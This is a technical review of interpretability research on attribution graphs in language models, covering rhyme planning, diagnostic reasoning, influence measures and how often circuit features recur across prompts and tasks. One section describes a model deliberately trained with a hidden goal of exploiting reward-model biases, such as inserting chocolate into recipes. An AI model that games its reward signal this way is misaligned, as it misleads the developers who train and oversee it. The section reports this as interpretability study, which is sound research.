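Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only a billion parameters. They averaged the difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, and added it at a single token. In one example, changing the rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight" turned "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of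 the second line, and asked the model to supply that word. The model chose a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have helped to prepare for the rhyme.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen left the new rhyme features on while comparing the two wordings, which could have masked a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but even a fairly small effect could beat chance. The wording may help somewhat without being built around the rhyme as clearly as it was in Haiku's line about the rabbit.

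These open models also seem to carry forward a sound more than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the second line towards "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a whole family of rhymes had a larger effect. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. These heads are generic across the couplets the researchers examined but not across planning tasks, since they contribute little when the model plans an answer to a question.

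The newline, where Haiku's "rabbit" features are active, also matters less in most of the other models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity. The classifiers worked well at the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activity there with activity from a prompt with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme, in 63% of completions at the most effective layer. The other models relied on the last word of the first line instead. A feature that is active on the newline could therefore represent the rhyme without helping to produce it.

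A model can complete even the carrot prompt without planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". These groups combined to promote "habit" only at the last moment, and no feature for the word influenced the earlier part of the line. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation, which is what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. Gemma-2-2B sometimes plans when writing code, so improvising here doesn't mean it can't plan.

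Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the position test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with public cross-layer transcoders. In one Gemma example, injecting a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from almost zero to 46%, but only when it was injected at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the planning site in Haiku, but reported in a July 2026 correction that the same intervention has no effect at the newline in these models. An effect on the next word doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, but it does show that features for particular rhyme words, or for groups of them, can control the ending in small models too.

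### From symptoms to a diagnosis

In the preeclampsia example, the intermediate step is a disease rather than a state, as it was in the Dallas graph. Lindsey and colleagues described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Haiku to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt.

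Some of the features in the graph are most active on the word "preeclampsia", others on descriptions of its symptoms, and others on almost any discussion of the condition. The researchers grouped all of these into one supernode. Of the features for the patient's condition and symptoms that feed into it, pregnancy contributes by far the most, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contribute less. The supernode then promotes features for further signs of the disease, including the two likely answers. Features for an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, are active at the same time.

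When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia group, the features for its other signs became inactive, and Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis, gallbladder disease. This suggests that the disease features determine the question and that another diagnosis can replace preeclampsia in that role when its features are suppressed.

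*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical discussion of this example, argues that if Haiku were merely repeating medical text, edges should run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances". On this view, the path through preeclampsia can justify trust in the model's diagnoses in similar cases. The suppression test is evidence that this path matters, but a direct path could exist beside it, as in the Dallas graph. Lindsey and colleagues stress that their diagram is partial and that many other medical features were active, some with little apparent relevance. They chose textbook symptoms with a clear leading diagnosis, and they warn against using such graphs to justify trusting medical answers without an expert.

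The preeclampsia features are bespoke in a family of varied medical cases, though many prompts about that disease could use them. The pregnancy and blood-pressure features should recur much more widely. It is less clear whether the step from a disease to another of its symptoms is generic. Researchers could test this with a swap like the one from Texas to California, replacing the preeclampsia features with those for another disease. If Haiku then asked about a symptom of that disease, the result would show that the rest of the circuit works with more than one diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues report no such swap. The appetite result suggests that the step may be generic, but gallbladder features were already active on the prompt and may have had their own link to that symptom.

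### Three further patients

Lindsey and colleagues describe three more medical graphs briefly, without interventions.

| Patient | Haiku's question | Main condition features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden severe headache at the gym, with nausea and dizziness | Neck stiffness | Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) |
| Severe headache, confusion, fever, stiff neck and sensitivity to light | Rash | Meningitis |
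| Worsening fatigue and breathlessness, with swollen ankles | Chest pain | Heart failure and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) |

In the first two graphs, the path again runs from symptoms to a condition and then to another symptom. The first graph also contains features for meningitis symptoms, although meningitis was not a particularly likely diagnosis. These features receive input from both the headache and the haemorrhage features. The researchers conclude more generally that Haiku seems to combine many rules of thumb, some more clinically sound than others.

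The chest-pain case is harder to interpret. Features for swollen ankles and breathlessness activate the heart-failure features, as a doctor might expect. The features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and it isn't clear what else activates them. Both groups promote "chest", as do more general features for cardiovascular symptoms.

Chest pain is a good symptom to ask about because acute coronary syndrome more typically causes sudden or severe chest pain than heart failure does, so the answer helps distinguish them. But Lindsey and colleagues could not determine whether Haiku had compared how likely the symptom was under each diagnosis, nor whether it was influenced by the immediate threat to life from acute coronary syndrome.

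The graph is equally compatible with simple addition. If both diagnoses and the general cardiovascular features each raise the score of "chest pain", it can become the top answer without any comparison between the diagnoses. Suppressing the heart-failure features might help distinguish these explanations. Under simple addition, this should weaken "chest pain" a little. If Haiku were selecting a symptom that separates the two diagnoses, suppressing one diagnosis should remove much of the basis for selecting that symptom, and the answer might change more.

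The preeclampsia example doesn't resolve this either. Visual disturbances could be the symptom that best separates preeclampsia from gallbladder disease, or just one strongly associated with the leading diagnosis. In the second case, Haiku would only need to rank the diagnoses and then recall a symptom of the top one.

### Which diagnostic steps are generic

The clearest generic parts of these graphs are features for common findings, such as headache or high blood pressure, and for broad groups of symptoms, such as neurological or cardiovascular ones. The sequence from findings to a condition to another finding also recurs. But the conditions and many of the links differ from case to case, so the shared sequence doesn't mean that Haiku uses one diagnostic procedure.

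The published descriptions do not include a feature for choosing the most informative question, or a "say a symptom" group like the "say a capital" group. Such features may still exist, since all four prompts ask what the doctor should ask next and the simplified diagrams leave out "boring" features.

Neck stiffness could be used to test whether Haiku reuses features. In the gym case it is the symptom Haiku picks as the one to ask about, while in the meningitis case it is evidence for the diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues don't report whether the same features represent it in both roles. If they do, Haiku reuses the concept at different points in the two circuits. The meningitis features in the two graphs may also overlap, even though they belong to different supernodes, so they would be worth comparing too.

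Later work has done little to settle these questions. Arora and colleagues also tested their automated grouping method on prompts about harmful medical advice, which extends circuit tracing to another kind of medical answer, but they didn't study how a model moves from symptoms to a diagnosis. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, another type of dictionary, on medical text for Gemma-2 models. Some of the resulting features were clinically relevant, including one for taste sensations whose description predicted its activity with a score of 0.94 out of 1. Dictionaries like this could help researchers label the medical parts of a graph more precisely, but a list of features doesn't show which ones a model combines to reach a diagnosis.

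## Measuring how much of a graph is generic

Counting features gives the same weight to one that decides the answer and one that barely affects it. Gemma's graphs for Dallas and Oakland share 148 features, for example, but that count doesn't show how much either answer depends on them. Researchers need to measure how much each feature matters, as well as how often it recurs, to work out what share of a graph is generic.

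### Node influence

The usual measure is node influence, the summed strength of all paths from a node to the output. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value, then divide it by the total of all the edges into the same target, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. Let $A$ be the matrix of these normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The entries of $A$ therefore give the strength of one-step paths, those of $A^2$ give the total strength of two-step paths, and so on. Adding up paths of every length gives

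$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A node's influence is its entry in the row of $B$ for the output token. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the researchers average their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

In an invented example, the output "Austin" receives an input of 3 from a "say Austin" feature and 1 from a Texas feature, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after normalising. The "say Austin" feature receives 80% of its input from the Texas feature and 20% from an error node. The Texas feature receives all of its input from the word "Dallas". The influence of "say Austin" is 0.75. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 through "say Austin", or 0.85 in total. The word "Dallas" also has 0.85, and the error node has 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15.

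A node's influence is also the probability that we pass through it if we walk backwards from the output, choosing each edge with probability equal to its normalised weight. The average walk in this example visits 2.6 nodes, so the influences add up to 2.6. The sum counts the same flow more than once when nodes lie on the same path, as "say Austin" and Texas do here.

Taking absolute values has a drawback too. The late feature in Haiku that lowers the probability of "Austin" counts as much as it would if it raised that probability by the same amount. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but this ignores inhibition.

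The same weights can be used to measure how much of a graph the dictionary explains. The replacement score is the share of the flow into the output that starts from the words of the prompt and passes only through features. In the example it is 0.85, because 15% of the walks end at the error node. The completeness score is the share of nodes' direct inputs that do not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. In the example it is about 0.94, because on average 0.15 of the 2.6 steps in a walk lead to an error node.

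Completeness is more lenient than the replacement score, and the gap between them grows as paths get longer. On a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders scored almost as well on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Their graphs have longer paths, and a single error node anywhere on a path keeps it from counting toward the replacement score.

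### A generic share

We can combine influence with recurrence by taking a weighted average, which we will call the generic share. It is an illustration and does not come from a published study. Let $m_i$ be the influence of feature $i$ on one prompt, and let $r_i$ be the fraction of the graphs for the other prompts in a family that contain it. The generic share is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

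$G$ ranges from 0, when no feature recurs, to 1, when every feature recurs in every graph. The sums include only features because error nodes never recur and would lower $G$ whenever the dictionary explained the prompt poorly.

The table applies this to the Dallas question, using invented influences and treating each group as a single feature. One family contains questions about the capitals of other states, and the other contains different questions about Dallas and its state, such as who governs the state containing Dallas.

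| Group | Influence | In graphs for other state capitals | In graphs for other questions about Dallas and its state |
|---|---:|---|---|
| capital | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| say a capital | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Texas | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| say Austin | 0.20 | No | No |
| Dallas | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| **Generic share** | | **0.45** | **0.35** |

Both figures are correct for the same graph. The first describes how much of it the model could reuse for another state, and the second how much it could reuse for another question about the same place. A family split equally between the two kinds of question would give 0.40. But $G$ would also be 0.40 in the very different case where each of the five groups recurred in 40% of the graphs, so anyone reporting $G$ should also report the spread of the $r_i$ values.

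Because of this repeated counting, $G$ also depends on how many steps the dictionary uses. Suppose the graph had one more Texas-specific feature between "Texas" and "say Austin", also with an influence of 0.20. The total would rise to 1.20, and $G$ for the state-capital family would fall from 0.45 to about 0.38, even though the answer would not depend on Texas any more than before. Splitting broad features into narrower ones can also lower $G$.

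A researcher could avoid the repeated counting by adapting the replacement score. This would mean treating bespoke features as error nodes and measuring how much of the flow from the prompt to the output passes only through generic features. Each path is then counted once, but a single bespoke feature makes the whole path count as bespoke. Every path from Dallas to "Austin" passes through at least one, so all of them would count as bespoke, even those that also use generic features.

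### Published figures for whole graphs

Birardi and Paulo report a measure similar to $G$. They compare two graphs from the same domain and call a feature part of the scaffold if it appears in both and belongs to the same supernode in each. Scaffold influence, the share of a graph's total influence that these features carry, is about half for Dallas and Oakland.

| Features | Number | Share of influence, Dallas | Share of influence, Oakland |
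|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In both graphs, same supernode | 119 | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| In both graphs, different supernodes | 29 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| In one graph only | 55 (Dallas), 62 (Oakland) | 21.7% | 19.5% |

Scaffold influence leaves out features whose label changes between the graphs, such as those that go from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". $G$ would include them because it counts every feature that recurs, and they raise the share to 62.9% in both graphs. The three rows add up to about 85% of the influence for Dallas and 82% for Oakland. The rest presumably belongs to nodes outside the comparison, such as error nodes. If we leave it out of the total, the share rises to about 75%. The share for these two graphs can therefore range from about a half to three quarters, depending on what counts as recurring and what the total includes.

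Birardi and Paulo also give figures for each of their four domains.

| Domain | Scaffold influence, whole graph | Layers 0 to 5 | Layer 16 onwards | Shared features with the same label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US states | 53.0% | 74.6% | 16.3% | 76.6% |
| Products | 42.2% | 62.1% | 10.3% | 65.2% |
| Paintings | 35.9% | 50.9% | 9.2% | 71.0% |
| Books | 25.3% | 39.7% | 4.3% | 47.5% |

The whole-graph figures seem to be averages over all pairs of prompts. If so, they are equivalent to $G$ averaged over the prompts in the domain, except that a feature counts only if it keeps its label. This condition matters most for books, where fewer than half of the shared features kept their labels. Birardi and Paulo think this is partly because their keyword matching handles literary names such as "Anna Karenina" badly. We can roughly correct for the label condition by dividing each scaffold figure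 by the share of features that kept their label. This assumes that shared features have about the same influence whether or not their label changed, which is true of the Dallas graph. The corrected figures run from about 51% for paintings to 69% for states, with books at 53%, so much of the apparent difference between books and states probably comes from the labels.

The scaffold's share of the influence falls from the early layers to the late ones in every domain. For US states, it drops from about three quarters to a sixth. The early layers mostly process the wording of the question, which hardly changes within a domain, while the late layers select one answer. The 53% figure for the whole graph averages over this difference.

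It also reflects a narrow prompt family. All the questions in a domain follow one template, so some of the scaffold may consist of features that respond to the template itself. Li and Subramani conclude that in the two-names task in Gemma-2-2B, the shared features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Asking about state capitals in many different wordings would better show how much of the recall mechanism is generic.

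Other studies measure how often features recur across graphs, but not what share of each graph the recurring features make up. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced graphs back from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in a model's internal activity. For each of four concepts, they took the features that best predicted the probe's score and checked how often these appeared in the graphs for 100 prompts. They appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This suggests that the graphs have a common core, but most features are rare, so even a feature 21 times as common as average may be missing from many graphs. A common feature also doesn't necessarily help to detect the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative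 texts, so it seems to recognise the kind of text rather than the sentiment.

Their experiments also show that the generic share of a prompt's graph depends on which output a researcher traces. They compared the probe's graph with the next token's graph on the same prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features found only in the next-token graph changed the next token in at least 92% of cases but hardly affected the probe's score. Removing features found only in the probe graph lowered that score for most concepts and mostly left the next token unchanged. Two graphs for one prompt can therefore contain largely different mechanisms, and one may be more generic than the other.

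*Circuit-Diff* (2026) offers a way to combine strength and recurrence without a yes-or-no test for whether a feature is present. The method takes several phrasings of one fact, adds up each feature's scores over all token positions in a phrasing, and divides by that phrasing's median. If $\Phi_i(p)$ is the resulting score of feature $i$ on phrasing $p$, the pooled score over $m$ phrasings is

$$\text{MPD}_i = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

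Setting $\rho$ to ½ favours features that recur across phrasings, and setting it to 2 favours those that are strong on any one phrasing. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. With $\rho$ at ½, the pooled scores are 1 and 0.25, but with $\rho$ at 2 they are 1 and 2. A feature that scores high with $\rho$ at ½ and low with $\rho$ at 2 is likely to be generic for that fact, but it could still be bespoke to the fact, because all the phrasings concern the same one.

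### What pruning removes

Researchers usually compare pruned graphs, and pruning can change which features seem to recur. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. They prune edges similarly, with a 98% threshold. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary, chosen to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. For a prompt about an invented "International Advanced Security Group", the node threshold had the following effect, with pruned nodes counted as errors in the completeness scores.

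| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 95% to 80% of influence removes 181 of the 236 nodes. The removed nodes average less than 0.1% of the influence each, compared with about 1.5% for the 55 that remain. The table doesn't show whether the removed nodes are mostly generic or mostly bespoke.

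In the Dallas graph, scaffold features have an average influence of 0.43%, compared with 0.39% for features found only in that graph. In the Oakland graph, the averages are 0.41% and 0.31%. If these averages are a fair guide, stricter pruning would remove a somewhat larger share of the bespoke features than of the scaffold features, at least on these two prompts. But a few very strong features of either kind could be raising the averages, and the researchers had already dropped the weakest features from both graphs.

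Pruning can also make generic features look less generic, because a feature appears in all the graphs only if it clears the threshold on every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues made antonym graphs for Haiku in three languages. In each language, features for the idea of an antonym and for smallness lead to features for largeness, and other features that track the language help select the right word. Of the 27 multilingual features, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in every graph.

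Losing half of the 20 features doesn't take very heavy pruning. If each feature had an 80% chance of surviving in any one graph, independently of the other graphs, about half would survive in all three, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. $G$ is less sensitive to pruning than a count of features present in every graph, because a feature that appears in two of the three graphs still contributes to $G$.

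There is probably also a real difference between the languages. The multilingual features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on the English words "big" and "large" than on their equivalents in other languages. The same feature could therefore pass the threshold in English but not in Chinese, even though it contributes to the output in both.

Interventions suggest that the shared mechanism is more general than 10 out of 27 implies. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and put in synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time, although this required six times the features' normal activity. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. The antonym features also seem to act partly by changing where the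 model attends. Attribution graphs don't capture this, so influence scores probably understate how much these features matter.

The counts of 20 and 10 out of 27 cover only features that the researchers selected from groups that looked multilingual, so neither is a share of the whole graph. They leave out the features that track each language and those that promote a word in only one language, and they give every feature equal weight. Calculating a generic share for these graphs would require the influence of all their features, preferably before pruning. The published Haiku graphs are not ideal for this, because Lindsey and colleagues tagged some nodes of interest so that pruning would not remove them.

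### Simplified diagrams and boring features

The simplified diagrams in the Anthropic papers are even less suitable. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out the boring features. A low score might reflect only those omissions, so it wouldn't show whether the researchers had understood the interesting part of the computation.

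Birardi and Paulo scored one human grouping, the public annotation of Gemma's Dallas graph. Its 21 features have a completeness of 0.70, not far below the 0.83 of the much larger automatic groups, but a replacement score of only 0.30. By these measures, 21 well-chosen features account for a good part of the graph, but most of the flow from the prompt to the answer passes through other nodes. Some of those nodes may be boring and others may be part of a mechanism that nobody has labelled, and the scores can't distinguish the two.

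Ameisen and colleagues suggest leaving out the features present on every prompt in a family, which would help separate generic features from bespoke ones. In the invented Dallas example, this would remove "capital" and "say a capital", the features common to the state-capital family, which carry 45% of the influence. The remaining 55% would be what distinguishes Dallas from other cities. A researcher could then score a diagram on that part alone, without penalizing it for omitting the common features.

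It is hard to decide when a feature counts as present. In the antonym graphs, this rule would remove 20 of the 27 shared features if "present" meant active, but only 10 if it meant included in the pruned graphs. The other 10 would stay in the diagram and appear specific to one language. A softer rule would multiply each feature's influence by $1 - r_i$, which reduces its influence in proportion to how often it recurs. The remaining total divided by the original total then equals $1 - G$.

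### When a weak path decides the answer

Influence measures how much a feature contributes to an output, which is different from whether the output would change without it. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The model had read documents describing a fictional study of biases in reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training, and had learned to give answers that would exploit those biases. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

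Lindsey and colleagues had already found several features related to reward-model biases. The clearest was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat formatting. For a family of chats, this feature is about as generic as possible. It and the related features also help produce other odd habits. For example, after writing a poem on request, the model often adds a rhyme about having written it. Suppressing the bias features where the model begins this extra rhyme lowered its probability from about 48% to 12%.

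In the soup graph, the bias features promote "chocolate" quite weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Several features for other aspects of cooking, such as herbs, promote it directly and more strongly. The researchers conclude that training also gave the model a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate in any recipe. When they suppressed the generic bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables", although influence alone would have led us to attribute "chocolate" mainly to the hardwired tendency and only a small share to those features.

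A small contribution can change the model's answer when the top two scores are close. Suppose the recipe features give "chocolate" a score of 8, the bias features add 1.5, and "vegetables" scores 9. The bias features supply only about 16% of the score for "chocolate", but without them "vegetables" scores higher by 1. In the real experiment, the researchers pushed the bias features below zero, which is a stronger intervention than removing them. The result shows that these features can change the answer, but not that the model would have answered "vegetables" if they had merely been inactive. In the planning study, features with a small share of the influence could also determine the choice between "a" and "an", so the problem affects bespoke features as well as generic ones.

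The reverse also happens. When Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma answer "Austin" on prompts about other states, the few human-labelled features they amplified had on average only 1.4% of the influence in the Dallas graph. Yet amplifying these worked far more often than amplifying the 100 most influential features, which had 14.6%. The researchers could try more combinations with the labelled features, but even allowing for that, the most influential features evidently don't always determine which capital the model names. Many of them may be generic features that help it name a capital at all.

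Influence is still a useful guide on average. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on a sample of 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than the strength of its direct edge to the output did, and much better than how active the feature was. Influence is therefore a reasonable weight for estimating the generic share of a whole graph. But to find out whether an answer depends on its generic features, researchers have to suppress them and see whether the answer changes.

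## Whether the same features recur across prompts and tasks

The Dallas and Oakland questions differ by one word, so much overlap between their graphs was likely. Counting how often features recur across many prompts and several tasks is more informative. If the features that matter for one sum also matter for most other sums, they are generic within addition. But if they matter just as much when the model answers a science question, finding them in a graph explains little about how the model adds.

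Li and Subramani tested for recurrence across prompts and across tasks in the same models. They worked mainly with attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons, then repeated the test with features in one model.

### A thousand prompts per task

The five models are Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. They have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. The six tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the two-names task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

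For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer, and kept the top 10% of parts as that prompt's circuit. The estimate relies on a corrupted prompt that looks similar but has a different answer, such as another sum if the original prompt is a sum. A part scores highly if its activity differs between the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

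Let $C_i$ be the circuit for prompt $i$, and $n$ the number of prompts. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every part $c$ that appears in at least a fraction $P$ of the prompts' circuits. Reuse is then the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c \in C_i] \ge P \right\}, \qquad \text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

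If a prompt's circuit has 20 parts and 18 of them belong to the task's circuit, that prompt scores 90%. The measure resembles the generic share $G$, but it weights all parts equally, and a part counts fully if it passes the threshold and not at all otherwise. The main results use a threshold of 50%.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani switched off each task's circuit in turn and recorded the accuracy on all six tasks. A specificity gap near zero means that accuracy on a task falls about as much when another task's circuit is switched off as when its own is. They ran the whole analysis with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in a part's activity between the two prompts by a gradient, which estimates how strongly the answer depends on that activity. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the prompts, while RelP calculates it once, with attention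 patterns and normalisation frozen as in an attribution graph.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks therefore recur across a task's prompts but are hardly specific to that task, while circuits of neurons are specific to their task but mostly don't recur from prompt to prompt. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced each part's activity with its average instead of zero. On most tasks, removing either kind of circuit did more damage than removing a random set of parts of the same size and make-up, so the recurring parts matter. The exceptions were the logic task and, for neurons, the two-names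 task.

Much of the high reuse occurs because the parts being compared are large. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% is 24 heads and blocks. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for addition contained all 28 of the model's blocks. Each block holds thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. The neuron circuits for different tasks had almost nothing in common, except for those of the two science sets.

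Low reuse of neurons is also fairly weak evidence against a common mechanism. A lookup feature for one pair of final digits applies to only 2% of sums, so it cannot pass a 50% threshold. A model that used one complete addition table for every sum could still score low on this measure, because different sums would use different entries.

Changing the attribution method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as before, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The overlap between methods was still much higher than chance, since two random sets that each held a tenth of the model would have an overlap of about 0.05. In the Gemma models, RelP selected many attention heads, while EAP-IG selected almost none. A list of recurring parts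 from one method is therefore a poor guide to what another would find, even though both methods give the same contrast between blocks and neurons.

### The same test with sparse features

One feature can represent an idea that the model spreads over many neurons, so features might be reused more than neurons. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B with public sparse autoencoders, which have about 16,000 features per layer. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with more than 90% on every task for heads and blocks. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits but much smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

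Most of the gain over neurons comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature reuse was 29% on the colour questions, 22% on the two-names task and between 2% and 5% on the others. When a feature had to recur in 75% of prompts instead of 50%, reuse was no higher than 8.4% on any task. The features that recur in addition must be fairly broad to pass the lower threshold, so they can't be lookup features for single pairs of digits.

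In the two-names task, the recurring features evidently don't choose the name. Removing all 256 of them left the model's accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top-ranked features made the right name at least 100,000 times less likely. The earlier conclusion that the recurring features encode the sentence template is based on these two results.

These figures apply only indirectly to attribution graphs, because they describe autoencoder features rather than transcoder features. The autoencoders in this test learn to reproduce the residual stream after each layer, so their features describe what the model represents at that point, whichever earlier block put it there. Transcoder features approximate what the MLP blocks compute, so they describe steps in the computation. If an attention head copies information about Texas to the last word of a prompt, an autoencoder feature for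 Texas can be active there even if no MLP block has used the information.

The difference also affects feature counts. A concept that stays in the residual stream for ten layers could appear as ten autoencoder features, one for each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder might need only one. Ameisen and colleagues chose transcoders because transcoder features replace the nonlinear MLP step, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. Li and Subramani did not test cross-layer transcoders, citing the cost of training dictionaries for all their models and doubts about whether such features are natural units of the model.

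Using corrupted prompts probably also lowers the measured reuse of features. A feature that is equally active on a prompt and its corrupted version gets a score of zero. Features that mark a text as arithmetic will often be equally active on two sums, so this method drops many features that an attribution graph would keep. In the same model, Birardi and Paulo found that features common to two questions about state capitals carried 53% of a graph's influence on average. The 17.3% figure is compatible with this because it leaves out some of the most generic features, does not account for how much each feature matters, and comes from a different kind of dictionary. It may be closer to the share that remains after removing the boring features.

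### A shared algorithm or parts that every task needs?

Earlier studies drew more optimistic conclusions from overlap. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports that the attention heads shared by the two-names and colour tasks in GPT-2 Medium seem to play similar roles in both. In each task, one set of heads detects a repeated word, either the name that occurs twice or the object the question asks about. Later "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt to the output. "Inhibition" heads use the repetition to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the names task, while three other heads use it to steer them towards the right item in the colour task.

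GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The inhibition heads were active on these questions too, but they inhibited all the colours rather than just the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the two-names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also changed as expected from the two-names circuit. This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap between the circuits, because the researchers used what they knew about one task's circuit to improve accuracy on the other task.

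*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied tasks that are more obviously alike: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for all three share a sequence of steps. An early attention head detects neighbouring members of a series, a second passes this information to the last word, and a third attends to the most recent member. An MLP block then does most of the computation that produces the next member. Removing any of these three heads from the circuit lowered performance by at least 27% on every series. Llama-2-7B has heads with similar roles.

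To see how far the shared parts extend, Lan and colleagues removed from Llama-2-7B the attention heads it uses to continue a series, then tested it on two-digit addition. The model failed on 98% to 100% of the problems, compared with 33% when they removed random parts instead. They take this as a sign that addition and continuing a series share circuits.

*Circuit Compositions* trained a small model from scratch on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing and repeating. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30, while the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42. The lower range is hard to interpret because some circuits are large enough to overlap considerably by chance. The largest keeps 39% of the model's activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.24.

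Mondorf and colleagues also combined the circuit for repeating a string with the one for reversing it. Neither circuit alone could do the "echo" operation, which repeats only the last symbol, but the combined circuit got 78% of cases right. The researchers see this as some evidence that models have modular parts they can recombine. The combined circuit might also do better simply because it is larger and so closer to the whole network, which can do all ten operations.

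Li and Subramani object that circuits may share parts simply because any task would need them. Their circuits for addition and school science overlap, even though the two tasks have no obvious algorithm in common. When they split pairs of circuits into shared and exclusive parts, removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Only the parts exclusive to addition were clearly task-specific. Without them, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

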